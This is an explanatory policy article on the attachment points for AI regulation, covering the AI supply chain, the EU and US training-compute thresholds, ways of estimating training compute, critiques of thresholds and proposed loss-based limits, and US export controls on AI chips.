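# Where AI regulation can attach: compute, facilities, companies, market entry, use and auditors

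## The AI supply chain and the points where a duty can attach

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of binding rules for how organisations build, sell and use AI systems. Each rule needs an attachment point, or regulatory hook, which is the fact, object, actor or event that brings a legal duty into force. Legislators can choose from many attachment points because several organisations work on an AI product before it reaches users. Existing laws and bills attach duties to the amount of computation used to develop a model, to chips and data centres, to the size of a company, to the sale of a product, to its use in important decisions and to the work of independent auditors. What each attachment point can achieve depends on who does what in making an AI product, and on a few technical terms.

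### How developers make and run a model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Inference is running the finished model, such as when someone sends a question and a computer uses the weights to work out an answer.

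Both take computing power, which the industry calls compute. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁶ operations.

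Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job, usually with a much smaller set of data. It is part of post-training, the work that follows the first and largest stage, pretraining. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a policy paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, pretraining was once generally thought to take roughly 99 percent of a model's training compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent. Many models also give better answers when their operator lets them compute for longer on each question, so part of their ability now comes from inference. Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. In distillation, a developer trains a new and usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model picks up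 much of the skill with a fraction of the computation.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or fine-tune it. Other developers keep their weights private and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. These developers can monitor requests and cut off a customer's access. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up both powers over that model.

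### From the chip to the patient

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains a large language model (a model that works with text), a second fine-tunes it for the app, and two hospitals supply the data for the fine-tuning. The chain starts with hardware companies and ends with the doctors and patients.

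The chain starts with chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. They know what they sold and to whom, but little about what the chips are used to compute. Their power lies in deciding who gets the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that hardware suits oversight better than other ingredients of AI because inspectors can detect it, owners can keep others from using it, anyone with access can count it, and few companies supply it.

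The chips go into a data centre, whose owner provides the land, power and cooling. A cloud provider, which often owns the building too, rents out the computing over the internet. It already keeps technical records for billing and for managing its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a provider could probably use these records to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and to measure how much computing each consumed. The provider could also cut off a customer's access. But it can't tell from a computing bill that a model will later write medical notes, and checking a customer's code or data takes more intrusive methods that compromise confidentiality.

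The model developer, next in the chain, chooses the training data, sets the model's basic behaviour and runs the early tests. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them. Developers also appear to tell the public little about use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the request of the state's governor, cites a 2024 index in which developers scored 15 percent on average for openness about the effects of their models, their worst result in any area. The index measures disclosure, so some developers may know more than they publish. Those that release open weights may have no means of finding out how their models are used.

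The company that fine-tunes the model may also build the application, with its recording function, screens and user accounts, or it may leave that to another firm. Older AI systems for a single task usually came out of one tightly connected process. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that general-purpose models have added a layer of firms that adapt and integrate other people's models, and that their work changes the product itself. These firms know their own data and can test their own version, but they have far less control over the model they bought. Hopkins and colleagues show that an update to the underlying model can break the products built on it, and that the downstream firm may be unable to fix this through changes of its own. The firm may not even know there is a problem. For example, if the hospitals' records overlapped with the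 original developer's training text, the app could be overconfident about those cases, and the app company would have no reason to check.

A hospital that adopts the app is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. (Reed and colleagues call the hospital a user, and use "deployer" for the firms in the middle of the chain.) The hospital understands the setting best. It knows its patients, what a wrong summary might lead to, and whether a doctor has time to read each one before it enters the file, and it can change that setting. But it may not know about faults that arose further up the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons: suppliers keep information confidential, a supplier may not have noticed the risk it created, and some risks arise only when several components work together.

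*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a similar case, a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays. The tool's developer bought the voice recognition from another company, so a hospital using the tool depends on a supplier it did not choose. Brown concludes that information about a system has to pass down the supply chain, and that reports of faults have to pass back up to whoever can repair them. The firm that deals with the hospital may be a small business without the access or skill to make the repair.

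The patient has no part in producing the summary but may suffer most from an error in it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that contributors to such systems often document little about what they depend on or who depends on them. A patient can ask the hospital for a correction but will struggle to trace a fault beyond the hospital.

Real supply chains are less orderly than this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from public documents about 36 model providers. The search found more than 13,000 documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026, which yielded a network of about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing those that appeared only rarely. Many held several roles. A cloud provider, for example, may train its own models and also sell other companies' models. One entry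 records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. In a hand check of 50 random entries, 45 were fully correct, one had a wrong status, and four could no longer be checked. Incomplete coverage is a larger weakness, because private contracts do not appear, the search ran in English, and the map is densest around the big model providers. A regulator therefore could not rely on it to find every firm between a developer and a hospital.

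Any description of the AI supply chain has to choose where the chain begins. Voluntary guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, sorts companies into three groups, according to OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*: suppliers of inputs, companies that design, develop and deploy AI, and users. The first group includes hardware suppliers, but the guidance leaves out the mining and manufacturing behind that hardware, according to *OECD publishes responsible AI due diligence guidance for multinational enterprise*, a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Separate OECD guidance covers those activities.

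### Trigger, duty-holder and duty

Debates about "regulating models" or "regulating uses" often confuse three parts of a rule. The trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must act. The duty is what they must do.

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese uses an example from air pollution that separates a rule's trigger, duty-holder and duty. If a rule limits how much a factory can emit from any one smokestack, the trigger is the smokestack, the duty-holder is the factory, and the duty is to stay below the limit. If officials measure the factory's total emissions instead, the factory is still the duty-holder, but this change of trigger alone lets its manager run one smokestack dirtier and another cleaner.

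The same separation works for AI. The combinations below are illustrations.

| Attachment point | Trigger | Duty-holder | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A training run exceeds a set number of operations | Model developer | Test the model for dangerous abilities and report the results |
| Chips, data centres and cloud services | A customer rents more than a set amount of computing | Cloud provider | Establish who the customer is and keep records |
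| Company size | Yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set sum | The company that spends it | Publish a plan for managing severe risks |
| Market entry | A company first offers a system in a territory | The company that offers it | Document the design and testing |
| Use | An organisation uses a system to help decide on a job or a loan | That organisation | Tell the applicant and offer a review |
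| Independent audit | An auditor agrees to examine a developer | The auditor | Stay independent and report what it finds |

Legislators can also use one thing to trigger a rule and apply its duties to another. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a rule triggered by a single large model, with duties that cover all of the developer's conduct, including its security and its vetting of staff. Such a rule would address risks that no inspection of the model could uncover, but it would still need a workable definition of a large model.

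### Six tests for an attachment point

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived requirements for legal definitions from general principles of EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and able to survive technical change, and should cover neither too much nor too little. The California report adds questions about when a quantity becomes known and whether outsiders can verify it. Together with the question of who has the power to reduce a risk, these give six tests: measurability, fit with risk, timing, power to act, ease of escape and needless burden.

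The trigger for a duty should be measurable. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that every element of a legal definition correspond to something officials can observe or find in documents. Training compute seems well suited to this because it is a number, but someone must still decide whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data, one of several accounting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. Someone other than the company should also be able to do the count. The California report, citing experience in New York, warns that a rule may have no effect if companies alone determine whether it covers them.

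A number can be precise and still have little to do with danger, so its fit with risk needs a separate test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it to select models for closer scrutiny but never to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies, which are common in law, but ask where the risk comes from. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate medicines one by one. A bank's products can become unsafe at any time through a lapse in its procedures, so regulators supervise the bank. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a model is more like a medicine or a bank's product.

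The quantities that developers know earliest are also the furthest removed from actual harm. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it. It learns the results of safety tests only once there is a model to test, and the effects on the public only after release. The California report points out that a rule can hardly require careful handling of training data if the developer discovers after release that the rule applies.

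Who should hold a duty depends partly on who has the power to act. Reed and colleagues discuss the argument that an organisation can fairly answer for a risk only if it both knows about the risk and can control it. In the medical app, no single organisation knows about and can control every risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software suppliers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users who had no practical control over the risks. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user, here the hospital, as the main duty-holder and give companies further up the supply chain duties in proportion to their contribution. This is fairer, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* observes that the lines between these companies are blurred, and that working out who changed what makes oversight more expensive and lawsuits longer.

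Activity can escape a trigger by design or by accident. A developer may keep a training run just below a numerical limit, or divide its spending among several subsidiaries, though courts have long experience of disregarding such arrangements. Technical change can have the same effect without bad faith. Distillation, for example, can produce a capable model from a small training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if duties began only when a developer found a dangerous property in its model, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

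A rule can also impose needless burdens by covering too much. Schuett found that common definitions of AI are broad enough to include game-playing programs, which hardly need regulation. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed compute threshold can also come to cover many developers when legislators meant it for only a handful. Those developers then have to pay for compliance, and the regulator's few technical experts have to divide their time among companies that pose little danger.

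## Training compute: the EU and US thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law applies to a model. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The Act defines these as models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. It sets extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, and it uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify them.

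### How the EU presumption works

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can observe these capabilities before the model exists, and experts may disagree about them even afterwards. The Act therefore presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

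The provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It must do so within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which usually happens long before training ends. In the notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must supply evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its classification. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it.

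A model below the threshold can still come under these duties if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months.

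The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

### The American line at 10²⁶

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A company training such a model, or planning to, had to tell the federal government, describe how it protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also covered large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, because a fairly small model of this kind might help someone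 design a pathogen.

The American order was simpler than the European law. It classified nothing as risky and had no rebuttal procedure, because crossing the threshold mainly triggered reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted its 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws and added a revenue test for their heavier duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, lists both states, along with Illinois, as having laws on frontier AI.

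### Estimating a model's training compute

Engineers often estimate training compute from two facts about a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

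Two older models show how the formula works. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after training its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU line and below the US one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula needs this smaller, "active" number. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, below both lines. Using the total number of parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the EU line.

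A comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B suggests that training compute is an unreliable measure of ability. DeepSeek's technical report put V3 ahead in mathematics, programming and multilingual tests, although V3 took less than a tenth of the computation to train.

An auditor with access to a company's hardware records can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching the EU threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed. In practice it would take more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

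Both methods leave open which work counts as training. A recital to the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) counts all work meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent, and that companies fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical.

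Their figures for fine-tuning are out of date. Reasoning training is a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, reports that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pretraining compute was growing only four- to fivefold a year. A law that left out post-training would now miss a substantial and growing part of training. The practical objection still applies, especially where a different company does the fine-tuning.

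### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds, though a fairly modest one. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it as an initial filter to decide which models officials should be told about and which ones companies should examine closely. They would normally base a model's safeguards on the results of that examination rather than on the compute figure. A law could require some precautions at the threshold itself, provided that companies can drop any that prove unnecessary.

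Their argument for compute begins with scaling laws, the observed relationships between pretraining compute and how well a model predicts text. Better prediction tends to go with greater ability. A more capable model is more useful to malicious users, and more people rely on it, so its failures matter more. Compute is also easy to calculate and known early, and a cloud provider could check it without seeing the company's code. A developer that tries to get under a threshold simply by cutting its training compute will usually get a weaker model.

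A high compute threshold also spares small firms that cannot afford very large training runs. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, develops this point. It appeared soon after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned compute thresholds in 2024. Critics wanted officials to look at what models can do, but the article argues that this would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that clearly pose no serious danger. Officials therefore need a way to choose which models to test, and alternatives such as the number of users are known only after release, when it may be too late.

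The Transformer article recommends compute thresholds only for dangers that do not exist yet but might appear in the next generation of models, such as serious help with building a biological weapon. As of 2024, the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so it made sense to look for new dangers in them first. The article does not recommend thresholds for problems like biased decisions or fake sexual images, which smaller models can cause just as well.

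### Hooker's objection and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024, which Ansari summarises in *Beyond Training* (2026). Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Thresholds also ignore how the way people run a model after training can make it more capable. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the existing rules and overlooks the limited purpose a threshold can serve. Part of the dispute is about whether a threshold is a filter or a complete system of regulation. Heim and Koessler are largely right about the law, since the EU combines its threshold with rebuttal and designation. But a filter still has to catch the right models, and newer evidence favours Hooker on that point.

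Some of this evidence concerns efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical method that puts many different tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. They estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year, meaning that a developer could reach the same ability with a sixth of the compute a year later. If a capability costs 10²⁶ operations today, its cost after *t* years is

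10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

After one year, the training compute required is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It falls below 10²⁵ after about 15 months (1.29 years), because 6^1.29 is about 10. After two years it is under 3 × 10²⁴, less than the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.

The rate is uncertain, but even a threefold yearly gain would bring the compute needed below the EU threshold in about 25 months. Heim and Koessler recognised that better algorithms would erode any fixed threshold, but they expected a gradual change that regulators could follow and did not regard it as a way of circumventing the rule. However, the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. At either rate, a threshold that was right in the first draft would have been wrong by a factor of ten before the law entered into force.

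The efficiency estimate alone does not refute the Transformer argument. Each new ability may still appear first in a huge training run, which the threshold catches, and reach smaller runs only later, so officials would at least have had a warning. A disclosure by the AI company Anthropic has made this harder to rely on. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities. Many used considerably less than 10²⁶, and the figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

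A duty that applied model by model at 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of that year's releases from one of the leading developers. The disclosure applies only to most of one company's models, and a reply on LessWrong noted that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10²⁶. It also gives only an upper limit, so many of the models could still be above the EU's lower threshold. Even so, a compute threshold is much less useful for catching new dangers if a model can set a record for ability while staying below it.

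Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Analysts who had only public information were wrong by enough to put models on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Outsiders such as a cloud provider or an inspector with access to the records may be able to verify the figure, so a regulator would need a right to see those records.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Much of that compute goes into experiments, which a count of the operations used to train one final model excludes.

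### Ability that the count leaves out

Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of training operations. Developers can also make a model more capable with computation that the usual count omits or gives too little weight.

The clearest case is inference-time computation, in which a model writes out long chains of reasoning or attempts a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does much more work per question. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but rules based on training compute would not count the extra work. None of the EU, US and British compute thresholds in Ansari's table attaches a duty to inference.

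Reasoning training makes this approach more effective. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra reasoning training and probably started from the same base model. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. Part of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer on each question. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though OpenAI has not published the figures. A training compute total that weights every operation equally would therefore be nearly the same for both models.

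Newer data fit this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the faster progress is connected to these methods.

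A distilled model is trained on the outputs of a stronger model, its teacher, so it benefits from all the compute that went into the teacher. Epoch AI observes that policies typically count only the new model's own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Generating artificial training data also takes compute, which the AI Act counts but the American order did not. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and producing that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining.

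Companies can also build on an existing model, such as one with open weights. They pay only for what they add, although the product also contains the first developer's work. The EU has a separate rule for firms that modify models. Giving a model tools to search the web, run programs and check its own results also lets it complete tasks it otherwise could not, with no further training.

Companies usually distil their large models into small ones to get a faster and cheaper product, and they built reasoning models because those models work better. Treating these practices as evasion would punish ordinary engineering, but if legislators ignored them, the compute threshold would become a worse indicator of ability each year.

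Regulators could respond by supervising inference as well. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and found that, for fifteen of them, a major provider already used the necessary technology commercially. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a state that runs models itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards that the developer built into the weights. Ansari's ratings also cover only large commercial providers, so they provide little evidence about models that people download and run on their own machines, as they are likely to do with small distilled models.

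### Who gets caught: the dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

A low threshold has the opposite problem of catching companies that legislators did not intend to cover. This became a political issue in the United States in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft turned Anthropic's existing policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices.

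The draft bill treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said on October 17 that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups. On November 30 he added that leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

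Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the second of these remarks. If frontier models can take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, they exceed a 10²⁵ threshold by less than a factor of ten. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would exempt most of Anthropic's own 2026 models, which would seem to defeat the purpose of a law about frontier AI.

The warning about the future is stronger. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million. Most start-ups do not spend that much on a single training run, but a well-funded one could, and the price of computing tends to fall. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end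 of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also expected each year to add more models than the one before. One company can produce several models, so even the high figure would cover far fewer companies than most of Silicon Valley, but it would still be a great many models for a regulator that planned to study a handful closely.

How much this matters depends on what a company has to do once it crosses the compute threshold. A short notification costs little, but Anthropic's draft requires outside evaluators to assess a company's models and practices for catastrophic risk, which could be expensive for a small firm.

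Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI while giving the department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what makes a model safe. Cimino later said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it. Hashim's criticism and Sacks's complaint about which companies the draft covers can both be right, since a law can cover too many companies and still require too little of the few that matter most.

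### Capability tests, pretraining loss and movable lines

A law could instead apply its duties to any model that exceeds a set score on tests of what it can do, such as tests of hacking or biological knowledge. These tests track the risk much better than compute does, and Heim and Koessler would use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. They are less suitable as a first trigger because they come late in a model's development, and a developer could avoid the duties by testing badly or not at all.

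Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, after which they can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, report that the abilities that could speed up AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to test. A statute that named a particular test and score would soon need amending, just like one that named a number of operations. A combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues built would last longer, since its keepers can add harder tests as old ones become too easy, but someone would have to decide which tests to include.

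In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as a measure between compute and capability (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. At each point in a test document, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

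Loss has one clear advantage over a count of operations. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger base model with the same compute, the loss falls but the count doesn't change. OpenAI's own figures show how much this could matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

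Pachocki suggests that AI developers agree among themselves on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If a law used loss as its trigger, it would apply later than a law based on compute but earlier than one based on tests of the finished product, because developers can forecast loss before training but can only measure it once a model exists.

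Differences in how companies measure loss are a serious obstacle to a common limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for this, but the companies would also need to use the same test documents, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. A regulator could keep a secret set of test documents, provided no developer had trained on them.

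Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Like a count of pretraining compute, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming. A company that reached a loss limit could therefore keep improving its models through post-training.

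Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing and could form one part of a larger agreement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, likewise calls loss a good candidate for one measure among several. The case for using loss is weaker in a statute than in research, because a company facing legal duties has more reason to exploit the gaps.

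A simpler reform would keep compute as the measure and change the threshold, but it is hard to know whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models can reach the same ability with less compute. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more small companies will cross it, and so is evidence that the models just above it are harmless. In late 2026 there are strong reasons for both. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10²⁶ is too high to cover important models, while the forecast by Kumar and Manning suggests that 10²⁵ will soon cover too many models to supervise closely.

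Regulators could keep the threshold fixed and multiply a model's training compute by an estimate of how much algorithms have improved since a base year. Researchers call the result effective compute. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations one year after the base year would count as 6 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. The adjustment would address Hooker's objection, but it would strengthen Sacks's by bringing more small companies under the law each year.

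Kumar and Manning considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of newly covered models would stay at about 14 to 16 a year until 2028, which a small expert office could handle. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. The threshold would also rise as the largest companies spent more, whether or not the models below it had become any safer. If a run of 10²⁶ operations produced a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, another company's run of the same size would no longer be covered once anyone trained a model with more than 10²⁷.

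## Chips, data centres and cloud services: export controls and customer checks

A compute threshold relies on a number that the developer calculates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Legislators can instead regulate the export of chips, the data centres that house them, or the contracts under which customers rent them. Officials can count chips, measure a building's electricity use and read a customer's bill without the developer's help. The United States has tried all three approaches, mainly for national security, but only its controls on chip exports have a long record of enforcement.

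### Which chips need a licence

US export law requires a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries or customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, added advanced AI chips to the list in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. The chips have the code 3A090, and computers containing them 4A090.

A chip's speed decides whether it belongs on the list. The bureau uses a score called total processing performance:

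total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Longer numbers take more work, so they count for more in the formula. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Chips that score 4,800 or more are on the list. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also listed if it is fast for its size, because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips to do the work of a large one.

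Anyone with the technical specifications can do this calculation, but chipmakers can also easily design chips that stay below the trigger. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the rules would have covered a chip of its size. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 anyway.

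The duty to get a licence falls on whoever exports the chip, re-exports it from another country or, in some cases, hands it over within a foreign country. Under the 2023 rules, exporters needed a licence for China and several dozen other countries. They also needed one for customers elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A sale to an independent company in Singapore generally needed no licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

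The bureau has since loosened its rules for exporting some chips to China. Until January 2026, it refused licences by default. It then began to judge applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That range includes the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but not Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. Exports of advanced chips to China still faced strict licensing in December 2026, according to *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Gulf News.

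These controls address only the danger that a rival state will obtain computing power for its armed forces or its AI industry. They place no duty on an American developer that trains a dangerous model in the United States.

### Megaspeed and the trail after a sale

An export licence covers the transfer of a chip, but the danger depends on where the chip ends up and who uses it. Ansari points out that export controls rely on officials being able to confirm the final user, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting the same computing power from a cloud provider. The controls do not give officials these abilities. A long-running investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, offers some evidence of how well officials and suppliers can manage without them.

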